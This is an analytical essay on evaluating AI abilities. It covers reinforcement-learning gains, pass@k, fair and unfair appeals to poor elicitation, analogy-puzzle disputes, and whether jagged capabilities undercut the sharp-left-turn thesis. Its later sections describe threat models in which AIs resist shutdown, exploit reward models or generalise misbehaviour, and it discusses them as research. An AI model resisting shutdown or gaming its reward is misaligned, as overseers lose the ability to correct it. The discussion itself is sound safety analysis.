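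Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, claim that the sceptical result doesn't hold for models that use tools. They tested agents on questions that need two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching in each, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the reinforcement-trained model solved 81. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84.

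A net gain of four questions is weak evidence for the claim. The trained model solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. And 64 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a question, since a model with a 3% success rate would fail that often about one time in seven. Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the improvement as a shift towards strategies that the base model already used, which sounds more like elicitation than a new ability.

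Even where training clearly helps, the new skill may not extend far beyond the training tasks. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with forms of expression absent from training, but they stayed weak on some structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. These figures are ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

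Trained models do worse when a problem calls for a different kind of approach. Sun and colleagues' models handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but did poorly on problems that needed an unconventional solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the kinds of mathematics it had practised, but its accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

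### Why one success in many attempts is weak evidence

The sceptical argument depends on counting a problem as solvable if the base model ever gets it right. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that even guessing will succeed if there are enough attempts. They give the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A base model solved every one of them at least once in 8,192 attempts. A program that picked one of the 30 answers at random would need far fewer, since it would have a 99% chance of success within 128 attempts:

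$$1-\left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^{128}\approx 0.99$$

A large *k* is more informative for programming, or for mathematics when someone checks the reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did for some problems. Even then, a model that finds a valid solution once in a thousand attempts usually can't identify it. The researchers can because they have the answer key, but a user without one has no way to choose among the thousand answers.

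Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a chosen share of attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several methods and tested it on mathematics problems that differed from the training problems. At a 20% threshold, the base model solved 14.9% of the problems and the best trained version solved 33.6%. At an 80% threshold, the base model solved 1.1% and the best trained version solved 23.3%.

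Much of the dispute depends on how often a model must succeed to count as having an ability. Reinforcement learning often adds nothing if a single success is enough, even though the same training adds a lot if success must be reliable. The factory puzzles are an exception, because the original model never solved one and the trained model almost always did.

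## When is "it was badly elicited" a fair reply, and when is it an excuse?

Whatever success rate we require before saying that a model has an ability, a model that falls short would sometimes have reached it under better conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled once OpenAI stopped the harness from discarding the model's reasoning. But people can say "it was badly elicited" after any failure, even when the model lacks the ability, so the reply needs its own evidence.

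### Why a failure can always have another cause

In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but logic doesn't show which.

Tests of models have the same structure. Let *A* be the claim that a model has some ability. Let *K*₁ be the assumption that the prompt was clear, *K*₂ that the model could produce the required format, *K*₃ that its budget was large enough, and so on. If all of these are true, the model should succeed (*S*):

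$$(A\land K_1\land\dots\land K_n)\Rightarrow S$$

If it doesn't succeed, then either *A* or at least one of the other assumptions is false:

$$\neg S\Rightarrow(\neg A\lor\neg K_1\lor\dots\lor\neg K_n)$$

Someone who wants to keep *A* can therefore give up one of the others instead. There will always be another to give up, because nobody can list everything that might affect a model's answer.

In 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that scientists may add an assumption to save a theory only if it makes the theory easier to test. In 1970, Imre Lakatos applied a similar idea to whole series of such changes. He called a research programme "progressive" if its changes led to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions came true, and "degenerating" if its changes only explained away failures after they happened.

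Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody found the planet he proposed, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it.

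Both of Le Verrier's proposals were reasonable because both specified where astronomers should look. OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness was like the first. It implied that keeping the model's reasoning would raise its score, which it did. Lawsen's suggestion that models had cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short was more like the second. It implied that the moves they did list would be correct, but many weren't. But "there is probably a prompt that works" doesn't specify anything to try.

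The prediction also has to cover more than the failure it explains, so success on new questions is much better evidence than success on the questions the model originally failed.

### When another explanation is better

Grzankowski and colleagues reach a similar position in a different way, by examining what they call the "robustness strategy", which treats a model's failures as evidence that it lacks an ability. On this reasoning, a model with the ability should succeed on every task that requires nothing else, so failing some of those tasks should make us less confident that it has the ability. They compare this to the case of a student who does well on a tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

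They accept that such failures can be good evidence, but they treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, so it doesn't work if something else explains the failure equally well. If a plausible alternative explains the failure better than a missing ability does, people may go on crediting the model with the ability.

If poor elicitation explains a failure as well as a missing ability does, we can't conclude that the ability is missing. But to claim that the model has the ability, we need poor elicitation to be the better explanation, and we need some prior reason to credit the model with the ability, such as success on other tasks.

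Grzankowski and colleagues also say that an explanation is better when it is simple, fits what people already know, and is informative enough to predict new behaviour. They object that "it's just predicting the next token" fits anything a model might write, and that sceptics apply it only in retrospect. The same objection applies to a vague appeal to poor elicitation, which fits any failure.

### Letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet

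A long dispute about analogies shows how hard these standards can be to apply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their analogy problems. Some were letter puzzles, such as what *i j k l* should become if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*. Most people answer *i j k m*.

GPT-3 might have solved these puzzles by relying on similar sequences in its training data. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got worse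 as the alphabet became stranger. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline for Llama-3.1 70B.

Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could follow the new alphabets. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time, even for letters that had moved. So it often failed to use the new order in an analogy even though it could follow it.

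The human participants saw a worked example first, which might have given them an unfair advantage over the models, as in the study of nested grammar that Lampinen criticised. But Lewis and Mitchell also tried giving the models a prompt based on the human instructions, including a worked example. The models did better with a plainer prompt, and Lewis and Mitchell reported those results.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' real problem was counting letter positions. When they tested this by letting GPT-4 run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people.

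Their published error counts show which puzzles it solved, out of ten of each kind:

| Kind of puzzle | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that doesn't fit | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

The single success in the top right is the best evidence for their explanation. GPT-4 had measured the gap between the letters in that puzzle, but in the nine puzzles of the same kind that it got wrong, it assumed a step of one without using code to measure the gap.

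Webb and colleagues also ruled out memorisation. Their puzzles had been online before GPT-4's training ended, so they repeated the test with a new alphabet and got nearly the same results.

By Popper's standard this was a fair reply, since its prediction could have failed. However, GPT-4 could also reason at length before answering when it had the tool, whereas its instructions without the tool were to give only the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning, and Webb and colleagues didn't report a run with reasoning but no code.

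Some evidence also suggests that GPT-4 had trouble with more than counting. In Lewis and Mitchell's first study, it did clearly worse than people at removing a repeated letter, which requires no counting. But the models were not clearly worse than people at extending a sequence, even though that requires finding the next letter in the new alphabet.

### Is counting part of the analogy?

Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question, and counting seems to qualify. Someone could see that the last letter moves forward two places, but lose their place in the alphabet and write the wrong letter. They would have found the analogy but slipped in applying it. Millière and Rathkopf add that people must also keep track of steps, but this may take them little effort because they can look back at the alphabet.

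Lewis and Mitchell disagree in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They argue that a solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the new order, which is what they designed the puzzles to test, and doesn't need to know that *b* is the sixth letter. They quote a rule that Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter, who invented the puzzles, had set long before: the answer should never depend on arithmetical facts about letters.

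On their view, the code tool changed the task. One of the scrambled alphabets begins *x y l k w b f z t n* and ends *p d i c s e*. If *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, then *p d i c* should become *p d i s*. With positions in place of letters, the puzzle is:

$$6\ 7\ 8\ 9\to 6\ 7\ 8\ 10;\qquad 21\ 22\ 23\ 24\to\ ?$$

This version requires no counting, but it is also much more familiar. Lewis and Mitchell argued that models depend on familiar material, so they too would expect GPT-4 to do better with numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

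*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports that children, like adults, easily applied what they knew to unfamiliar domains, while language models didn't. The children probably weren't numbering the letters, which supports the view that the puzzles don't require numbering.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests is harder to explain by counting. Webb and colleagues had also used grids of digits that follow a pattern, with the bottom-right entry left blank. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions. But the prompt asked for the answer alone, so GPT-4 may have had too little room to work it out.

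Whether counting explains the errors seems to depend on the puzzle. When letters move by two places, a solver has to keep track of steps, and losing track is weak evidence of trouble with analogies. When letters move by one, the solver needs only the next letter, which GPT-4 could already name, so a lack of room to reason is a better explanation than counting. These results are about GPT-4 and older models, and they don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

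### The same standard for successes

People who credit a model with an ability have to rule out other explanations too. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell recounts the classic case of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. His trainer wasn't cheating, since Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and in 1904 an official study concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

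A model can also pass a test without having the ability if it has memorized the test items. New items are the usual safeguard, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it is unclear how new they have to be. Changing the characters' names in a familiar story may not be enough.

A model can also score well by using a shortcut. In another test, people and models chose which of two stories was analogous to a third. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the correct story often resembled the original sentence by sentence, so they rewrote the correct stories to remove the resemblance. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, it isn't clear that GPT-4 relied on the resemblance more than people did. But before the rewrite, GPT-4 also got all 18 right when the correct story came first and only 13 when it came second, while the order made no difference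 to people.

Newer models can also reach right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models simple grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each one. When their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. This only suggests that the models relied on unintended rules, since a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but scoring the grids alone would not have revealed the gap.

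Finally, a prompt writer who knows the answers may give them away without meaning to, as Hans's questioners did with their faces. The equivalent of Pfungst's first test is to have someone who hasn't seen the questions write the prompt.

### Standards that people don't meet

Those who deny an ability can make the opposite mistake. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. For example, researchers have compared young children on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through Plexiglas, and assumed that the children's comfort did not contribute to their success.

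Buckner gives another example from image recognition. Neural networks confidently label some images that look meaningless to people, which critics took as proof that networks see nothing like people do. But the networks had to pick a label from a fixed list. When researchers gave people a list too, people could predict the networks' labels with high accuracy, which suggests that much of the apparent difference came from the test.

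People also make the kinds of errors that critics cite against models. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models gave the standard answer, that the surgeon is his mother, even when the riddle was changed so that the mother was dead. Many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

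The best protection against anthropofabulation is to test people on the same items. In Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, GPT-4 solved 27% of the puzzles that added one complication, such as a reversed sequence, but people solved only 36%. The gap was much wider on the simple puzzles, so those are better evidence that GPT-4 lacked an ability.

The scoring should be equally fair. Sorting a row of letters sometimes swaps the second and fourth, so a solver may reasonably make the same swap in the next row instead of sorting it. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors with the code tool (46%) followed a valid rule of this kind, similar to the 39% in Lewis and Mitchell's sample of human errors.

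### Rules for a fair appeal to poor elicitation

A defender of the model should name the obstacle before running the new test. Otherwise they can try many changes and credit whichever one happened to work. Separate evidence that the obstacle exists also helps. For instance, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several open models counted letters in words little better than chance. This weakly supports Webb and colleagues' explanation, because tokens can hide the letters inside a word, whereas the puzzles list the letters separately.

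The new test should then remove that obstacle and change nothing else. If performance recovers, the obstacle is the likely cause. The letter puzzles would need four runs, with and without code, each with and without written reasoning. A further run could give the model a list of which letter follows which. That would do the looking-up for the model without turning the letters into familiar numbers.

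The tester also needs a control task that the model should still fail with the same help. If the help raises every score, it may be solving the tasks itself. One control is to give the code tool to a weaker model that can't solve the puzzles even in the ordinary alphabet. If that model can then solve the scrambled ones, the tool is doing more than counting. Another is to supply false help, such as positions from a different alphabet, and see whether the answers go wrong in the expected way.

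The amount of information in the help matters because a large enough hint contains the answer. If any of 26 letters could fill each place, a four-letter answer takes about 19 bits to specify:

$$4\times\log_2 26\approx 18.8$$

A hint that only the last letter changes leaves 26 possibilities, or 4.7 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies three quarters of the answer. Some help adds no new information but still does part of the task. For example, the positions that GPT-4 looked up followed entirely from the alphabet in its prompt. Testers should therefore list the steps the help performs as well as the information it supplies.

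Choosing among prompts supplies information too. Suppose a model guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions, and a tester tries 1,024 prompts and keeps the best. Of the 2²⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers, 1,351 have at least 17 right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that some prompt scores 17 or more is:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1351}{2^{20}}\right)^{1024}\approx 73\%$$

The model would seem to have an ability that it lacks entirely. Testing the winning prompt on new questions would reveal this.

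Finally, both sides should say in advance what result would end the search for an ability. The number of failed attempts needed depends on how often the methods reveal an ability when a model has it. Without some limit, people can keep blaming poor elicitation no matter how many attempts fail.

Mitchell describes a dispute of this kind about infants. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they changed where it bounced, infants preferred the puppet from the scene with the bouncing. The original study's first author appealed to poor elicitation in 2015, replying that the new scenes might have kept infants from recognising what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a third group published a much larger replication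 of the 2007 study, across 37 laboratories, and found no significant preference for the helper.

For the letter puzzles, a defender of GPT-4 could agree to give up the counting explanation if the model solved fewer than half of 100 new puzzles even with the list of next letters and room to reason. Critics could agree to accept that it can reason by analogy if, under the same conditions, it did as well as people and still failed the control tasks. Anyone who later thought of another obstacle could reopen the question by naming that obstacle and predicting what would happen without it.

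## Can uneven abilities be cited against the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment?

The letter puzzles test one ability, but people also cite failures like GPT-4's as evidence about how AI will develop in general. According to the asymmetry thesis, AI systems' capabilities will carry over to new situations further than their alignment does. The worry is that an AI could become good at almost everything but stop acting as its developers intended. This worry may seem far-fetched if current models often can't carry a skill from one task to a very similar one.

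### Why capabilities might generalise further

Nate Soares gives the best-known version of the thesis in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that an AI will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same time.

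His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, which led to hunger, a sex drive and eventually a general intelligence that enabled people to reach the Moon. But people didn't adopt reproductive success as their goal once they could understand it, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

Soares imagines a company that trains AIs in video games to follow instructions and to let certain characters remove them from the game. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AIs' abilities suddenly improve by a large amount, and they start to resist being shut down, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

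He explains the difference with what he calls an "attractor well". Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all push an AI towards general competence. But a competent AI could pursue almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers want.

Soares's thesis is that capabilities generalise further than alignment once they "start to generalize real well", which he predicts will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, quoted in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, has the same condition.

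Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, split the idea into three claims. (Vika is the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna.)

- Capabilities will generalise to many domains without specific tuning for each.
- Alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this change.
- People won't be able to prevent the change or fix the alignment in time.

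They treat two further claims as optional: that capabilities in different domains will all generalise at the same time, and that this will happen suddenly.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent restatement written at the company Goodfire AI, doesn't depend on a sudden leap. It argues that almost any training makes a model more capable, even if the trainers make mistakes. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would still learn something useful. Training in good values has to be much more precise, because a mistake can teach the model the wrong values.

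The post also argues that capable models correct their own mistakes. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. If it uses such an answer to simulate a bridge, the simulation will go wrong, and the model can track down the error. But if the model has learned to want to make people emotionally dependent on it, no failed simulation will reveal that this desire is a mistake, and the model will judge the desire by the values it already has.

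### Why alignment might generalise further

Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. His main reason is that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it.

He sees the same pattern in how developers train language models. They often use a *reward model*, which scores the main model's answers according to what people would prefer. A reward model can be just one extra layer on top of a large model, which suggests that learning to judge is comparatively easy. Language models also learn about human values from ordinary text, because people discuss their values constantly.

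Millidge adds that caution is simpler for values than for capabilities. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, but it has no such simple fallback when it isn't sure how to achieve something.

These are good reasons to expect capable models to understand what people value, but Soares doesn't deny that they will. He wrote in advance that he wouldn't be reassured by a model that answered moral questions well, because a model can know what people want without being motivated by it. Millidge acknowledges some of this difficulty, saying that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the kinds of system he expects, and that a model trained hard against a reward model might learn to exploit the reward model's flaws.

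If Millidge is right about how easy judging is, that ease might extend an AI's abilities as well as its good conduct. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes Quintin Pope, a critic of Soares's argument, on how a system can teach itself by producing many outputs, scoring them, and training on the best. This works only if the system judges its outputs better than it produces them.

### The argument from jaggedness

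The objection to the asymmetry thesis goes roughly like this:

1. A current model's success at one task is a poor guide to its success at similar tasks.
2. If so, what models learn doesn't spread far beyond the tasks they trained on.
3. The asymmetry thesis requires capabilities to spread far.
4. So the asymmetry thesis is doubtful.

Several people hold parts of this argument. Melanie Mitchell states the first premise in The Yale Review, and cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General* supports the second premise. It accepts that one model can do a wide range of tasks, but notes that a model trained on the whole public web still struggles to adopt writing styles that many editors could manage. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, expects capabilities to stay extremely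 uneven.

These arguments are about capabilities, and applying them to the asymmetry thesis requires further argument. Other work comes closer to addressing the thesis by linking jaggedness to risk. *Asking Some of the Right Questions* treats more jagged capabilities as a reason to lower one's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged AI might depend on people to fill the gaps in its abilities, which would arguably make a loss of control less likely. But they also worry about a system with superhuman skill in one area and too little common sense to use it safely.

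Jaggedness could reduce the danger from AI even if the claim is true. An AI's skills might carry over to new situations better than its good conduct does, yet still be too uneven for it to escape human control.

The third premise is also too simple, because Soares's claim is conditional. Uneven abilities may show that capabilities haven't yet started to generalise very well. They don't show what would happen to alignment if they did. To see the difference, let *F* mean that capabilities generalise far and *M* that alignment then fails:

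$$P(F\text{ and }M)=P(F)\times P(M\mid F)$$

Suppose someone puts the first probability at 60% and the second at 70%, so the chance of both is 42%. Jaggedness might persuade them to lower the first to 40%, which reduces the chance of both to 28%. The overall risk falls by a third, but the second probability, which is the part about alignment, is still 70%.

Even without the condition, the thesis is a comparison. Someone could test it on a small scale by training a model in one domain and measuring how much of the improvement carries over to another:

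$$\text{carry-over}=\frac{\text{improvement in the new domain}}{\text{improvement in the training domain}}$$

Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 20% to 80% on programming tasks and from 20% to 50% on accounting tasks, so that half of the improvement carries over to accounting. The same training raises the share of tasks in which the model stays within its instructions from 60% to 90% for programming but only from 60% to 66% for accounting, so that a fifth of that improvement carries over. This hypothetical model is jagged, since it is much better at programming than at accounting, yet its capabilities have generalised further than its alignment.

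*Sharp Left Turn*, a post defending Soares's idea, stresses that the idea is a claim about what would cause alignment to fail, not just a summary of what people have seen so far. This makes the idea harder to refute by citing the weaknesses of current models. For the same reason, misconduct by current models only weakly supports the idea unless it results from the causes the idea describes.

The second premise has a different problem. A model's abilities can be uneven because its developers trained some of them harder than others, and that alone is little evidence of how far each one generalised. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* discusses Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming agents and whose models led in that area without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests this may be a sign of the limits of generalisation. Claude Fable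 5 has since beaten GPT-5.5 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so the weakness didn't last. But we can't tell from its score whether Anthropic had trained it more on mathematics or whether skills from other areas had carried over.

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that can't have leaked into their training data. If the scores followed general capability, that would be evidence that abilities generalise. But nobody knows what counts as unusual for a model trained on so much.

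*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* points out that software can check a formal proof perfectly, but nothing can do the same for moral philosophy, law or military strategy. It also cites, without endorsing, a report that early reasoning models improved at science and mathematics but got slightly worse at poetry. If capabilities grow mainly where answers can be checked, models don't correct their own mistakes as automatically as the Goodfire post suggests. This fits Mollick's experience with Claude Fable 5.2, which fixed problems only after he had pointed them out.

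### How elicitation changes the measured unevenness

The first premise depends on test scores, and test scores depend on elicitation. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index makes it possible to see how much. It first converts a model's score on each task, *x*, into a distance from the human average, *μ*, measured in human standard deviations, *σ*:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Morris and colleagues suggest capping these values, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme score doesn't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of the values across all *N* tasks:

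$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

They illustrate it with two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, while the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That puts the model 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which puts it 1.02 below. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between them:

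$$J=\frac{1.99-(-1.02)}{2}\approx 1.50$$

Now suppose, hypothetically, that better elicitation alone had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's puzzle score to 75%. Its value for that task would become 0.47, and the index would fall by half:

$$J=\frac{1.99-0.47}{2}=0.76$$

Nobody has shown that elicitation could do this for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 75% is the real score of a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, which had an index of 0.91 because it was also better at the mathematics. But the example shows that a model could look half as jagged without any change in its weights.

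OpenAI's o3 showed a smaller shift of this kind. Willison reports that it scored 82.8% on 400 public ARC-AGI puzzles in a cheaper mode and 91.5% with about 172 times as much computing. If Morris and colleagues' human figures apply to those puzzles, the extra computing moved o3 from 0.82 to 1.20 standard deviations above the human average.

Better elicitation can also make a model look more jagged. If a better prompt had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to full marks in mathematics without improving its puzzle score, its index would have risen to 1.76. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of nearly 0.5, because full marks are 2.5 standard deviations above the human average in the mathematics competition and only 1.6 in the puzzles.

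Morris and colleagues offer these two tasks only as an illustration, and a longer list would make the index less sensitive to any one of them. But however many tasks it covers, the index does not measure how closely each task resembled the model's training, which is the information needed for the second premise. A developer could make a model smoother by training it separately on every task in the list, even if nothing it learned from one carried over to another.

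### Does better elicitation answer the objection?

Someone who thinks capabilities generalise further than alignment can reply that the gaps in ability are partly due to poor elicitation. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, rose from 62.7% to 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning. If many other failures have the same cause, abilities generalise further than the scores suggest.

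Hidden abilities also fit Vika and colleagues' account of how a leap could happen. In what they call a "capability overhang", an AI improves at many skills but one weak skill holds the others back. Once something removes that obstacle, the AI can suddenly do much more. They compare this to putting worked examples in a prompt, and suggest access to memory as another possible trigger. Uneven abilities are therefore compatible with a coming leap, but they aren't evidence for one, because an AI that really lacks most of the abilities would look much the same.

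But an ability that needs special help for each task hasn't generalised in the sense the thesis requires. Vika and colleagues define generalisation as doing well in new domains without domain-specific tuning. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one ARC-AGI-3 environment with a harness built for that environment but failed in an unfamiliar one, the people who built the harness had done much of the generalising. Astra's harness was the same for every game and contained no explanations of the games, so the result is much better evidence that the model's abilities had generalised.

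An AI might also learn to provide its own help. Vika and colleagues' possible mechanisms for a leap include systems that write documents for themselves or search for better prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar when its harness could develop its own memory, skills and tools, though some of its gain may have come from practice on the test games. If models could do this reliably on tasks they had never seen, their need for a special prompt would matter much less, because nobody would have to write it for them.

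The reply also applies only to gaps that someone has closed. Even coding agents did far worse than people on Zhang and colleagues' visual test. The open models Huang and colleagues tested still couldn't reliably search a space of possible plans after several kinds of help. Astra's success in games is no reason to assume that these gaps would close too. A defender needs separate evidence that each gap can be closed, and until that evidence exists, the critic can still cite the gap.

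### The same standard for conduct

Test conditions affect a model's conduct as well as its abilities. A model might refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply with it in another, or follow a rule in a short conversation and break it during a long task. So anyone who dismisses failures of ability as poor elicitation has to consider whether misconduct also resulted from the test, perhaps because the scenario was contrived or the instructions conflicted. Good conduct needs the same scrutiny, since an easy test or a carefully written prompt may have produced it.

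This demand for equal standards follows from using test results as evidence about new situations, though Soares, Millidge and the other participants in the dispute don't make it themselves. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes a position that would satisfy it, arguing that a future superintelligence may work so differently from language models that findings about one needn't apply to the other. Someone who accepts this can dismiss jaggedness as evidence about superintelligence, but must also dismiss current models' conduct, good or bad.

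Soares anticipated the complaint that he ignores good news. He replied that he was naming in advance some results he wouldn't count as evidence against him, such as good answers to moral questions. That is better than dismissing them afterwards. But by Lakatos's standard, a theory also has to predict something new, and Soares is vague about what would change his mind before a superintelligence exists. He mentions a better technical understanding of intelligence, and AI passing capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but says he hopes to recognise those thresholds when he sees them. He admits that expecting so little further warning is inconvenient.

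A few reliable successes can show that a model has an ability, but even under equal standards, no number of well-behaved test runs can show that it will behave well everywhere. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that developers need models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check. It therefore makes sense for safety tests to look for a model's best performance on dangerous tasks and its worst conduct.

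Comparing a model's best performance with its worst conduct can suggest an asymmetry where none exists. Suppose that in three setups a model succeeds at a task 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and behaves acceptably at the same rates. Its best performance is 90% and its worst conduct is 50%, although performance and conduct varied by the same amount. A critic could create the opposite impression by comparing the model's worst performance with its best conduct. A fair test of the claim would measure both in the same setups and summarise them in the same way.

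Emergent misalignment provides some direct evidence about how conduct generalises. Training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model could learn to keep its misbehaviour narrow, but only with an extra penalty during training. General misbehaviour fitted the training data better and was more robust when they disturbed the model.

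So a model can carry what it learns about conduct into other settings. Good conduct might spread in the same way, which would support Millidge's case. But the experiments also show that a small flaw in training can have wide effects, which is close to the worry in the Goodfire post. They don't compare the spread of conduct with the spread of skills, so they don't settle which generalises further.

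### Conclusions that depend on the cause of a gap

People draw at least three kinds of conclusion from a failed test, and the cause of the failure matters more for some conclusions than for others.

| Question | If the ability is absent | If the elicitation was poor |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most the model could do with expert help? | The low score is about right | The low score is misleading |
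| How reliable is the model in ordinary use? | It fails | It also fails until someone improves the setup |
| How far did its learning spread? | Less far than the task requires | Perhaps far enough, if general help is all it needs |

The cause of a failure matters most for the first question. Someone assessing whether criminals could use a model to attack a power grid has to assume they will try many prompts, write their own tools and pay for extra computing. If the model failed only because it ran out of tokens, an assessment that it can't help them is wrong. Success with task-specific help counts here because the attackers can provide that help, even though such success would be poor evidence that the model's abilities had generalised.

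For ordinary use, the score in the usual setup is often the right one. Morris and colleagues distinguish the jaggedness that developers measure from the jaggedness that users perceive, which may be greater if users don't know how to write a good prompt. Gans compares a model to a bridge whose long spans are unreliable. People who could see the long spans could use only the short ones. Similarly, users who learn where a model is reliable can avoid its weak spots, whatever the reason for them. The cause matters to users mainly because a better prompt is a much quicker fix than a new model.

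Only the third question bears on the asymmetry thesis, and answering it requires knowing what the model trained on. If a model has learned very similar tasks but still fails in a new domain despite fair elicitation, that is evidence that its capabilities don't generalise easily, and a reason to doubt Soares's forecast that capabilities will at some point generalise very far. To use the failure as evidence against the asymmetry itself, a critic would also have to show that the model's good conduct carried over to the new domain at least as well as its skills did.
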